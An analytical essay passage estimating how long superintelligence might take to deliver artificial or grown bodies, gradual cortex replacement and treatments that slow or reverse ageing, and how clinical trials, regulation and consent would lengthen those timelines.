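Regrowth is also slow, because nerve fibres grow about a millimetre a day under good conditions. The part of the spinal cord that controls the legs is at least 35 centimetres from the middle of the neck, so fibres growing all the way there would need about a year. They might instead connect to neurons just below the cut, which could relay the signals, but nobody knows how much control that would give a patient.

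### Growing a body without a brain

Donor bodies would always be scarce. A brain-dead donor can provide a heart, a liver, two lungs and two kidneys, which could save several people, and a head transplant would use all of them on one patient. Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025), in *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, discuss using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", bodies that couldn't be conscious or perceive anything. They want to use bodyoids for organs and research, and don't present them as bodies for brain transplants. The Free Press' *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (2025), a hostile reply, notes that the three admit nobody can make one yet.

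The founders of R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, privately pitched brainless human clones that could one day receive a customer's brain, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation summarised in Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies to Transfer Your Brain Into*. The company denies that it intends to make human clones and says it is developing monkey "organ sacks" to replace animal testing. MIT Technology Review found no evidence that R3 had cloned any animal larger than a rodent.

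The biologist Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, told the magazine that there were many barriers, including safety and the law. No artificial womb can carry a body to birth, so a woman would have to carry an abnormal fetus. Some children are born with most of the cortex missing, and R3's founder has used scans of them to argue that a body can live without it. But many of these children die young, and they still have a brainstem and glands that control breathing, temperature and growth. A bodyoid would need these too, or a machine that did the same work.

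The slowest step in making a new biological body is waiting for it to grow up. Bones, vessels and organs of the right size in the right places take years to form, even though one cell that doubles daily produces 30 trillion, about as many as an adult body has, in 45 days. The body needn't reach adulthood before a transplant, because a ten-year-old's heart already supplies a brain of nearly adult size. So the shortest wait at the natural rate of growth is perhaps eleven years from conception, and the patient would then have to go through puberty a second time.

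Faster growth doesn't seem to break any law of physics. A pig can go from 1.5 kilograms to over 100 in six months. But giving a child's body more hormones isn't enough. Children who reach puberty very early grow quickly at first but often end up short, because their bones stop growing too soon. A superintelligence would have to redesign human growth, and it could find some mistakes only by waiting for the body to grow. Lack of exercise is another problem, since a body that has never walked would have thin bones and weak muscles.

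An alternative is to make organs separately and assemble them. Lore and colleagues say that a full-sized organ may need 100 billion cells, and that printed tissue more than a few millimetres thick dies unless it has a network of blood vessels. Surgeons have successfully implanted bladders and other hollow organs grown this way, but not hearts, livers or kidneys. Joining dozens of these parts into a working body would be very difficult even for very good robots.

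### Replacing the brain a piece at a time

Either kind of body would still contain an old brain. Jean Hébert, an American neuroscientist, wants to rejuvenate the brain by replacing its outer layer, the neocortex, in small pieces. Surgeons would remove a little old tissue and graft in young tissue grown from stem cells. They would wait for the graft to connect and take on some of the surrounding tissue's work, then replace the next piece. Hébert thinks the person could survive this because the cortex can reorganise. For instance, when a tumour grows slowly through an area that controls speech, that control sometimes shifts to healthy tissue nearby. In 2024 ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, hired him to run a programme on brain repair.

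Lore and colleagues, who take the idea seriously, report that within four to eight weeks, tissue grafted into the visual cortex of mice began to process what the animals saw. In another experiment, human brain tissue grown from stem cells joined the circuits of newborn rats and influenced their behaviour. Companies are also testing transplanted neurons in people with Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. But those treatments add particular types of cell to a damaged area, which is much easier than rebuilding a piece of cortex with all its layers, blood vessels and long-distance wiring. Lore and colleagues say the wiring remains difficult to replace.

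The main doubt is whether memories would survive. A memory that depends on connections in the removed tissue would survive only if it was also stored elsewhere or had spread there before the operation. Nobody has shown that this happens reliably. Researchers could test it by training animals, replacing the relevant cortex in stages and checking what they remember. The method also does nothing for deeper parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus and brainstem, where there may be no neighbouring tissue that can take over.

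Human neurons mature much more slowly than mouse neurons, and they do so at roughly the same pace even when scientists graft them into a mouse. If surgeons replaced the cortex in 50 pieces, one at a time, and each graft took six months to become useful, the process would take 25 years. Replacing five pieces at a time would take five years but would put more of the person at risk in each round. Superintelligence could find better grafts and choose the safest order, but most of the wait would remain unless it also found a way to make neurons mature faster.

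### How long each route might take

Nobody seems to have published estimates of how long after superintelligence these technologies would arrive. The author inferred the ranges below from how long the steps would take. They assume generous funding, cover only the time to a first success, and exclude any delay for permission.

| Route | What superintelligence could shorten | What would still take time | Inferred range |
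|---|---|---|---|
| Machine body that keeps the head | Design of pumps, blood chemistry and controls | A series of animal trials, each lasting months | 2 to 5 years |
| Machine body for a bare brain | The same, plus working out how to send in sight, touch and position | Testing implants in living tissue, and learning to use the new senses | 4 to 12 years |
| Donor body | The search for treatments that guide nerve regrowth | About a year of regrowth in each large animal and patient | 4 to 10 years |
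| Body grown without a brain | Gene editing and the design of an artificial womb | Growth to the size of a ten-year-old | 12 to 20 years |
| Most of the neocortex replaced | Better grafts and a safer order of replacement | Maturation of neurons after each operation | 5 to 15 years |

The three-year estimate for a machine body that keeps the patient's head allows six months to build the equipment, four six-month rounds of animal trials, and six months with the first patient. Two failed rounds would add a year, while finding a good liver substitute early might save one. The five-year estimate for a donor body allows a year of experiments on mice, three rounds of a year each in larger animals, and a year for the patient to recover. An electronic bridge around the cut in the spinal cord might shorten that, if clumsy walking and a limited sense of touch count as being able to "feel and move".

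Growing a new biological body would take thirteen years, even if preparation took only two and growth only eleven. Growing many bodies at once, each with slightly different gene edits, would guard against some failures. But if they all developed a heart defect at the age of eight, it would take another eight years to find out whether their replacements were free of it.

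## How soon could ageing be slowed or reversed?

An effective treatment for ageing would let people keep the bodies and brains they already have. It could slow ageing, so that the body deteriorates less each year, or reverse it, so that an 80-year-old's body works like a younger person's. Curing the diseases of old age, such as cancer and heart disease, would do neither, because the patient would keep ageing and becoming more vulnerable to the next disease. Since the risk of dying rises steeply with age, treating ageing itself could add decades more life than curing those diseases.

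### Death rates double every eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. They double about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. The rise seems to slow after 80, but data errors may explain some of this.

Suppose a drug halved the risk of dying at every age. A 68-year-old taking it would have the death rate of an untreated 60-year-old, and an 88-year-old that of an untreated 80-year-old, so the drug would add only about eight years to the average life. Cutting the risk by 90% would add about 27 years. To raise the average lifespan from 80 to 150 this way, medicine would have to cut death rates about 430-fold.

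Slowing ageing would make the risk of death rise less steeply with age. *The economic value of targeting aging* represents this by multiplying a person's age by a constant. If the constant were a half from birth, a 100-year-old would have the health and death rate of a 50-year-old today, and an average life of 80 years would become about 144. It wouldn't quite double, because people would spend twice as long at each level of risk, so more of them would die before reaching the next.

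People who start treatment late gain much less. The next table assumes an average lifespan of 80 and death rates that double exactly every eight years.

| Treatment starting at age 60 | Average years left |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Halving death rates from then on | 30 |
| Slowing ageing to half speed | 35 |
| Reversing ageing by 20 years, once | 41 |
| Reversing ageing by 20 years, every 20 years | About 250 |

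The last figure is so high because people who keep returning to a biological age of 40 have only about an 8% chance of dying before the next treatment. It also depends on the tenth treatment working as well as the first. Even halving the speed of ageing, which would be astonishing, would take the average 60-year-old only to 95. Someone whose ageing was slowed from age 20 could expect to reach about 125.

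Aubrey de Grey, a theorist who has long argued that medicine can defeat ageing, warns against relying too much on this curve. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey On Gompertz Slopes*, he says that a pattern found in untreated species might not hold for people who receive future treatments. That is reasonable, since a treatment might repair some kinds of damage and leave others, and nobody knows what the death rates would then be. So the table is a better guide to which treatments matter most than to how long anyone would live.

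### What curing diseases would add

Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, calculates that eliminating cancer in Germany would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth. Gandjour also cites estimates of two to three years for the United States and about four for the Netherlands.

Curing a single disease would add little to the average lifespan because most people die of something else. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* estimates that ending American cancer deaths over 35 years would save 30.7 million people and 380 million years of life, or about 12 years for each person saved. If a fifth of the population would otherwise have died of cancer, the average gain across everyone is about two and a half years. Curing all heart and circulatory disease would add only 2.87 years, according to *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases*, because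 many of the people saved would soon die of cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's.

We can't simply add these figures together, as the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) pointed out. A cure for cancer is worth more to people who won't have a heart attack two years later. In *Anna's Life Expectancy*, Owen and Vaupel (1985) calculated what such a cure would do for a girl born in America in 1984. At the death rates of the time, it would have added little more than two years to her life expectancy. If death rates from each disease kept changing as they had in the 1970s, it would have added ten years, because far fewer people would die of heart disease and more would live long enough to get cancer.

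An AI that cured many diseases at once would therefore do more good than the separate estimates suggest, but the gain would still be limited. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) calculates that eliminating every disease whose burden keeps rising with age, including heart disease, dementia, type 2 diabetes and several cancers, would raise global life expectancy by 17.4 years, to just over 90. People would have about 20 more healthy years, but old people would still die of infections and other causes, and average lifespan would still be about 60 years short of 150.

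### Amodei's 150 years

Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan therefore requires treatments for ageing itself. He said at Davos in January 2025 that if doubling the human lifespan would take people a century, AI might do it in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The forecast therefore depends on whether human scientists would have doubled lifespan in a century without AI, and he gives three reasons to think they might.

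His first reason is that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, though he concedes that this came mainly from preventing early deaths. The evidence on old age is discouraging. Life expectancy for people who reach 100 has hardly changed, according to Fix (2026). *Universal patterns of aging* reports that death rates double with every eight years of age, and that this interval has stayed constant to within 10% since historical times. In a study of long-lived countries, average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 while maximum lifespan stayed the same, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024).

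Amodei replies in a footnote that smooth trends usually combine many very different advances, so he thinks human science would probably have found a way to continue this one. A new kind of advance has continued it before. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many people in the 1960s thought progress was over because medicine had nearly eliminated the main infectious diseases. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then produced another large gain.

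But even a century of such progress would fall well short of 150. American death rates fell by almost 2% a year on average in the 1970s, and by less at older ages, according to Owen and Vaupel. If death rates fell by 1% a year at every age for a century, the average person would gain about 12 years. At 2% a year, the gain would be about 23 years. Compressing that century of progress into a decade would only bring the same gain sooner.

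Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* objects that past medicine treated the diseases of old age rather than their cause, so its results are a poor guide to how well treatments for ageing itself would work. This is a good answer to people who think past trends rule out a lifespan of 150, but it also weakens Amodei's case, because he uses one of those trends to support his forecast.

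His second reason is that some turtles live for 200 years. *Hacking Aging* adds that in some species the risk of death stays level for long periods or even falls with age, so no natural law requires that risk to keep doubling. But as with the bowhead whale, this shows only that animals can be built that way. There is also some evidence of a limit to how long people can live as they are now. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* reports an estimate that, even in ideal conditions, the body's blood chemistry would become unable to support life between the ages of 120 and 150. A treatment that changed how people age might move that limit.

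Amodei's last reason is that some drugs, which he doesn't name, already increase maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50% with few ill effects. The same increase in people's average lifespan would raise it from 80 to between 100 and 120. An average of 150 would take an increase of almost 90%. Adding 25 to 50% to the human maximum of about 120 would give 150 to 180, but only a few exceptional people would live that long.

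### From worms and mice to people

People may not respond to treatments as well as rodents do. Friend (2025) reports in the New Yorker article *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* that more than 80% of treatments tested in animals fail in people. Laboratory mice are convenient for research on ageing because they live for only about two years, but they don't have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's disease.

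Researchers have been too optimistic about animal results before. In the 1990s they found that a single mutation could double the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*. Gordon Lithgow, a specialist in ageing, informally predicted that mammals would be living twice as long within five years, and Simon Melov, another specialist, thought they would do better than that. Melov later told Friend that the five- to ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

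Ageing is hard to slow partly because a treatment for one aspect of it can make another worse. Rapamycin, a drug popular with people who experiment on themselves, acts against senescent cells, worn-out cells that cause inflammation. But cells stop dividing when they become senescent, which helps to prevent tumours, so having too few senescent cells is dangerous. Eating much less has some of the same benefits as rapamycin, but can shrink muscles and impair neurons.

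A superintelligence could look for drugs that offset one another's harms when taken together. Fifty candidate drugs make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, far more than researchers could practically test by hand. Robots could test many combinations at once, and good predictions would rule out most of the rest, but each test in mice would still take a year or two.

Cellular reprogramming is a more direct attempt at reversal. It uses the technology behind cloning to turn back an adult cell's development. If the process is completed, the cell is no longer a skin or muscle cell and could cause a tumour, so researchers try to stop partway, when the cell is younger but still does its job. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* says that reprogramming has extended the remaining lives of old animals. This is encouraging because most people who want the treatment will already be adults.

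Treating a whole person means getting that balance right in trillions of cells of many kinds. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, which a specialist in cancer cells helped write, doubts that anyone can do this without serious side effects. Neurons must also keep the connections that hold a person's memories while the rest of the cell becomes younger. Researchers could at least check fairly quickly whether the memories survive, using the same kind of animal memory test as for replaced brain tissue.

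By 2025 some enthusiasts expected results in people soon. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had set up a prize worth up to $81 million for a treatment that made patients' muscles, brains and immune systems 20 years younger by 2030. Many of the doctors Friend interviewed doubted that anyone would manage it.

### Ageing clocks

Anyone trying to win such a prize needs a way to measure biological age. Ageing clocks estimate it from measurements such as blood chemistry or chemical marks on DNA. If researchers could trust a clock, they could use it as a surrogate marker, a substitute for measuring the outcome itself. They could treat people for a year and see whether the clock's estimate fell, instead of waiting decades to find out how long the patients lived. Amodei guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing the field lacks.

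He adds that they must be hard to fool. Grey hair is a fairly good sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer, and a drug could likewise change a clock's reading without extending life. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, a drug that greatly raised "good" cholesterol, because more patients died with it than without it. Signs of ageing can be just as misleading. Friend reports that people with four organs that are youthful for their age are much less likely to get kidney disease or arthritis, but that people with seven such organs have a greatly increased risk of diabetes and Parkinson's disease.

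Ageing clocks were supposed to let researchers judge a treatment without waiting to see whether people live longer. But to prove that a clock measures a treatment's benefit, researchers have to give people the treatment, see the clock's estimate fall, and then wait to find out whether those people live longer.

Existing records could partly break this circle. Some long-running studies have stored blood from people who have since died. A superintelligence could use half of those samples to build a clock and the other half to check its predictions, without waiting for new data. There may well be a common ageing process for the clock to measure. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* finds that death rates from heart disease and from cancer both rise by about 10% with each year of age, which would make sense if the same process drives both.

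A clock that predicts deaths in old records could still fail in a trial, as cholesterol did. Past drug trials that kept both blood samples and death records would help test the clock, because they show whether the people whose markers improved lived longer. Genetics could help too. Some people inherit a gene variant that acts like a weak drug taken from birth. Which siblings inherit it is a matter of chance, so comparing their lifespans is a bit like reading the results of a trial that began 80 years ago. With enough of this evidence, a superintelligence might soon have a clock that works for treatments similar to drugs people have already taken or gene variants they have inherited. It would have less reason to trust the clock for reprogramming, which may reset the DNA marks that many clocks measure.

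Reversing ageing may be harder than slowing it, but it would be much easier to prove, and researchers might hardly need an ageing clock to do so. About 50 in every 1,000 people aged 80 die within a year. If a treatment made them biologically 60, only about nine would die, and researchers would notice very quickly. If a treatment instead halved the speed of ageing from 60 onwards, people's death rate would be only 4% lower after a year and 29% lower after eight.

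### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (March 2026) rejected the claim that superintelligence would solve ageing within a few years in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. He argued that language models became good at writing because companies could train them on billions of examples, but that nobody has a comparable collection of detailed measurements from human bodies, and research papers are no substitute. In a later comment, he guessed that scientists have perhaps 0.01% of the data they need and said that collecting the rest would require informed consent from millions of people.

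He also argued that AI companies improve their models using quick reactions from users, while a treatment for ageing can have thousands of possible side effects that take years or decades to appear. He therefore thought that no amount of intelligence could shorten the trials.

One commenter replied that a superintelligence could collect its own data by running trillions of tiny experiments on tissue, making worms immortal, and testing repairs on some of the more than 20,000 people a year who donate their bodies to science. It might also simulate human biology from the atoms up. Miller said this piled one speculative assumption on top of another, and expected the first several thousand patients treated with cancer-killing nanorobots to die in gruesome ways. Another commenter accepted that slow experiments might be necessary but expected them to take a decade at most, and thought China would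 collect the data if Americans objected.

Miller and Kelly are right that a superintelligence couldn't get the answer just by reading. But by comparing it with language models, Miller assumes that it would need an enormous number of examples to learn biology, as they did to learn to write. Well-chosen experiments could greatly reduce the data it needed, so the 0.01% figure, for which he gives no calculation, is a poor guide to how long the work would take. Tissue experiments could provide much of the missing data.

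His point about slow feedback is harder to answer. Researchers can use dead bodies to test whether a repair reaches the right cells, but not whether it causes cancer five years later. Immortal worms would be impressive, but Lithgow and Melov have already learned how little can be inferred about mammals from long-lived worms. The first commenter agreed with much of this. They were highly confident that superintelligence would not end death quickly and easily, but thought it could plausibly develop a cure for ageing quickly, which people might be slow to accept.

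### How long the first success might take

The slow feedback matters more for some treatments than for others. The next table gives rough guesses of how long the experiments would take, not counting time for approval.

| Stage | Reversing ageing | Slowing it, with a reliable clock | Slowing it, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of tests in mice | 3 years | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| Tests in longer-lived animals | 2 years | 1 year | 4 years |
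| Trial in people | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Total | 7 years | 4.5 years | 18 years |

The reversal column assumes that researchers start with old mice, which die within about a year if the treatment fails. It also covers only one round of treatment. An 80-year-old made biologically 60 would live to about 103 on average, so a trial would have to repeat the treatment successfully before anyone could expect healthy lives well past 120. Repeating it might take another two years. The middle column leaves out the time needed to validate the clock.

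A first success within ten years of superintelligence therefore looks plausible if reprogramming or something like it works in people. If the best treatments only slow ageing and no ageing clock proves reliable, it would probably take closer to twenty years.

### Buying time for the next treatment

People who are already old don't need a complete cure straight away, as long as early treatments keep them alive until better ones arrive. De Grey (2004) argued in *Escape Velocity* that a modest success in extending life could lead to much larger ones.

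To reach longevity escape velocity, medicine has to add more than a year of life expectancy every year. A 70-year-old with 15 years left would live to 100 if medicine added six months every year, because her remaining time would shrink by only six months a year. If medicine added 1.2 years every year, she would have 17 years left at 80.

A person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each birthday, so to hold it steady, medicine must cut death rates at every age by about 8.3% a year. If death rates fell by 2% a year, as in the 1970s, each person's risk would still rise by about 7% a year. Fitting ten years of that progress into each year would cut death rates by 18% a year, which is easily enough. If the normal rate of progress at older ages is only 1% a year, the same speedup would cut them by 9.6% a year, which is barely enough.

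But keeping the risk of death steady does little for people whose risk is already high, and they need treatments that make them younger. If 80-year-olds have a 5% risk of dying each year and medicine keeps it at that level, about 40% of them will still die within ten years.

People may also spend the extra years in poor health. *The longevity dividend* describes a future in which medicine postpones fatal diseases while frailty and disability keep getting worse. It calls this the Tithonus error, after the man in Greek myth who lived for ever but kept ageing. Someone kept alive in that condition might be too weak for the next treatment.

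Each new problem may also be harder than the last. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, told Friend that biological problems get exponentially harder as researchers go deeper. The first treatments would deal with the damage that kills people in their eighties, which doctors have seen millions of times, but nobody has lived to 140, so doctors don't know what would kill people at that age. Long-lived animals might give some warning, but a superintelligence couldn't be sure until the first patients got there. If it then took 15 years to solve a problem that killed people within ten, most of those patients would die before the treatment was ready, even if the earlier treatments had arrived quickly.

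## How much would safety testing, law and consent add to the delay?

Most of the estimates so far cover only the time to a first success. They leave out the time it takes to get permission and the larger job of finding out whether a treatment is safe enough for ordinary patients. Testing a new drug in people now takes about ten years, and most drugs fail.

### Ten years of trials

A drug that looks promising in cells and animals normally goes through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review.

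| Stage | What happens | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | A small group, usually of healthy people, takes rising doses while doctors look for harm | 47% |
| Phase II | Patients with the disease take the drug, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose | 28% |
| Phase III | Many more patients take it, usually in comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment | 55% |
| Review | A regulator checks the evidence | 92% |

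These rates come from the data company Citeline (2024), which analysed 10,954 drug programmes from 2014 to 2023. Multiplying the rates together gives a new drug a 6.7% chance of approval.

The whole process took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive at the trial company IQVIA. Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the idle time between trials also grew by three months.

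AI could help reduce these failures. *Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77% of reported failures to biology, and a superintelligence that understood the body better should choose fewer bad drugs. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of recent AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I, although that phase provides little evidence of whether a drug works.

Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Hospitals still have to find a thousand patients to test a good drug, and the patients' bodies still need time to respond.

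She is right about any single drug. But a failure in Phase II can send researchers back several years, so a higher success rate would bring the first working treatment sooner. A superintelligence with enough money could also test many candidates at once. If 45 were in trials, each with a 6.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 95%, unless they all failed for the same reason, as treatments based on the same mistaken theory of ageing would.

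### Where the time goes for one AI-designed drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI software from the company Insilico Medicine chose the protein to block and designed the drug molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the target protein to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. The industry average is two and a half to four years, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*.

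The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021. In the Phase II trial, whose results came out in 2025, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Recruiting them took nine months, and the last patient finished in August 2024. The first Phase III patient didn't start until September 2026, when Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a trial in which 320 people would each take part for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after that start, in 2029 or 2030, if things go well.

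Rentosertib would then have spent at least about eight years in human testing, although patients in the two main trials would have taken it for at most 64 weeks. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved only 18 months. A superintelligence might save much more by preparing Phase III while Phase II was still running, handling the paperwork and searching medical records for suitable patients. If Phase I took two months, Phase II five, Phase III fifteen and review one, the eight years could shrink to about two. Teslo expects much smaller savings without legal reform, because hospitals and regulators would still have to act on whatever the AI prepared.

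The trial's results also show why a second trial was necessary. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. That is encouraging in a disease where lungs normally only get worse, but the two groups had only 18 and 17 people. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true difference between slightly below zero and about 240 millilitres.

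### Do treatments that work very well pass quickly?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. He says approval is much faster when a drug works really well.

The statistics support him. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (they call this 80% power). Each group needs about

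16 / d²

people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another anyway. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs 400 people in each group, while an effect of 1 needs only 16. Rentosertib's apparent effect was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which calls for about 36 people in each group, twice as many as the trial had.

The history of imatinib, a drug for one type of leukaemia, also supports his view. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on an adequate dose. American regulators approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it.

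An anti-ageing treatment with a large effect could be tested in a much smaller trial. If a treatment made 80-year-olds biologically 60, a one-year trial with about 260 people in each group would probably detect the benefit from deaths alone. The same trial would need roughly 180,000 people in each group for a drug that only halved the speed of ageing, because the drug would barely change the death rate in the first year.

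Even a drug that works well can take years to test if the outcome is rare. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Tests in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that nearly 84% pass Phase III. But fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so each trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two new drugs remained in late-stage trials. Bone density is much quicker to measure, but getting it qualified as a substitute for fractures took 12 years. An ageing clock might have to go through a similar process, even after scientists trusted it.

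### Harms that are rare or late

Large benefits don't make rare harms easier to find. If no serious harm appears among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which would leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. So treating 16 patients without serious harm can't rule out a harm that affects one person in six. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 harm takes about 3,000 people, and a 1-in-10,000 harm takes about 30,000.

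A dying patient might reasonably accept a treatment that kills one person in 50. For a healthy 40-year-old, even a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is high, because an American of that age has only about a 1-in-500 chance of dying in a given year. Radical life extension therefore needs much larger safety trials than a last-chance cancer drug.

Enrolling more patients doesn't shorten a safety trial when the harm takes years to develop. From 1999, doctors in Paris gave gene therapy to ten boys born without a working immune system, and it succeeded in nine. Four of the nine developed leukaemia two and a half to six years after treatment, because the inserted gene had switched on a cancer gene. If doctors had treated ten thousand boys on the same day, they would still have had to wait more than two years for the first case.

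Regulators often approve a treatment before all its late effects are known. They then require the maker to follow patients for years, up to 15 for some gene therapies. This makes the treatment available sooner, but the first users take on more of the risk.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of speed and says they took nine months. That fits the time between the first injection of Moderna's vaccine in March 2020 and its US emergency authorisation that December. No COVID-19 vaccine had full US approval until August 2021, when Pfizer and BioNTech's received it.

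Nearly all the usual causes of delay were missing. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work, companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators read results as they came in. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited more than 43,000 people in under four months. The virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon counted 170 cases of COVID-19 that began at least a week after a volunteer's second dose, 162 in people given the placebo and eight in people given the vaccine. Researchers could also build on decades of work on mRNA and years of work on related viruses.

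American regulators still wanted about two months of follow-up after the second dose, because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within six weeks. Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months in all. But the doses were three or four weeks apart, so to meet that schedule regulators would have had to rely largely on antibody levels or on deliberately infecting volunteers.

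The trial was also too small to detect a rare harm. About 22,000 people received the Pfizer vaccine, enough to rule out only harms more common than about one in 7,000. After millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors found that it caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men and teenage boys, at a rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 25,000 after the second dose. Most recovered, and the vaccines saved a great many lives, so the haste was clearly worthwhile. But a vaccine works within weeks and its harms nearly always appear within weeks, whereas the benefits and harms of a machine body or a treatment for ageing would probably take longer to appear.

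### Consent to something irreversible

Research ethics normally gives volunteers the right to withdraw at any time, for example by no longer taking the tablets in a drug trial. Someone whose brain has been sliced for scanning can't withdraw, and neither can the patient in a failed brain transplant, whose old body is gone.

A volunteer for uploading would consent beforehand, but the emulation would wake up in an experiment and might be confused or suffering and want to stop. It would need a way to refuse further tests, and perhaps to ask to be paused instead of deleted. In 2026 no country's law gave an emulation the right to do either. Idaho and Utah had passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, but no court had decided whether those laws would cover an emulated human.

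In most countries a doctor who kills a healthy volunteer is guilty of homicide, even if the volunteer gave written consent. In 2018 Nectome, a brain-preservation company, proposed using California's assisted dying law to pump preservatives into terminally ill people under anaesthetic. This was legally doubtful, because California lets patients take a lethal drug themselves but doesn't let anyone else administer it.

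Canada and the Netherlands allow euthanasia, and some patients there donate organs minutes after they die. A patient could perhaps donate a brain for scanning too. So the law might not delay a first upload much, provided that a few minutes without blood flow don't destroy anything the emulation needs. It would mostly limit the first volunteers to people who were already dying.

### What the law allowed in 2026

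The United States has no general approval process for surgical operations, so a hospital and its ethics committee could in principle agree to a brain transplant. But artificial organs, brain implants and laboratory-grown tissue need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA rejected Neuralink's first request for a human trial in 2022, partly out of concern that the implant's threads might move, and allowed a trial in May 2023. Some of the threads later moved in the first patient's brain.

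Drugs meant to keep healthy people young have no settled route to approval. The FDA normally approves drugs for particular diseases and has not treated ageing as one. In 2015 it was open to a trial testing whether metformin, a diabetes drug, delays several diseases of old age. The trial was to follow about 3,000 people for six years, but ten years later its organisers were still short of money. A company can instead win approval for one disease, after which American doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes. Rentosertib might reach healthy people this way. Insilico Medicine says the drug lowered patients' biological age on six ageing clocks, but nobody knows whether those patients will live longer.

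Several places already allow treatment earlier than usual:

| Place | What it allows | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 2018, patients with life-threatening illnesses and no approved options can try drugs that have passed Phase I | Companies can refuse to supply them |
| Montana | State laws from 2023 and 2025 extend this to people who aren't dying, and license clinics to treat them | Federal law may still restrict the supply of unapproved drugs |
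| Japan | Since 2014, cell and gene therapies can get temporary approval on early evidence | Two products lost or gave up approval in 2024, after follow-up failed to confirm their benefit |
| Australia | Most early trials need an ethics committee's approval and only a notification to the regulator | It mainly helps early trials |
| Próspera, Honduras | A semi-independent business zone where a company has sold unapproved gene therapy | Honduras's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024 |

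Teslo reports that Australian sites can start treating patients in about half the time American ones take, though that figure comes from informal interviews. Amodei suggests AI could help create more places with less bureaucracy.

One place with permissive rules might be enough for a first success, but it might not be enough to prove that a treatment is safe. A clinic that treats a few dozen rich customers, with no comparison group and no duty to publish, could operate for years without finding out whether its treatment works.

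Regulators can also move fast for one patient. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutation, about six months after they began work on it. The FDA took a week to approve their request. KJ would probably have died or suffered brain damage without treatment, so there was little reason to wait.

### How much time to add

Nobody has published forecasts of these delays, so the figures below are rough inferences. They assume that at least one suitable government is willing and that the treatment has a large effect.

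| Technology | Permission before a first success | Further time until it is safe enough for ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 0 to 2 years | 5 to 8 years |
| Machine body | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Brain transplantation | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Radical life extension | 6 months to 2 years | 4 to 10 years |

Six years of testing for life extension would allow one year to recruit 3,000 people and five to look for late harms. For the two kinds of new body, patients in desperate need might accept a 1% risk of a fatal defect, and ruling out a higher risk would take about 300 patients. Hospitals would need a year or two to train teams and treat that many patients, then several years to observe them.

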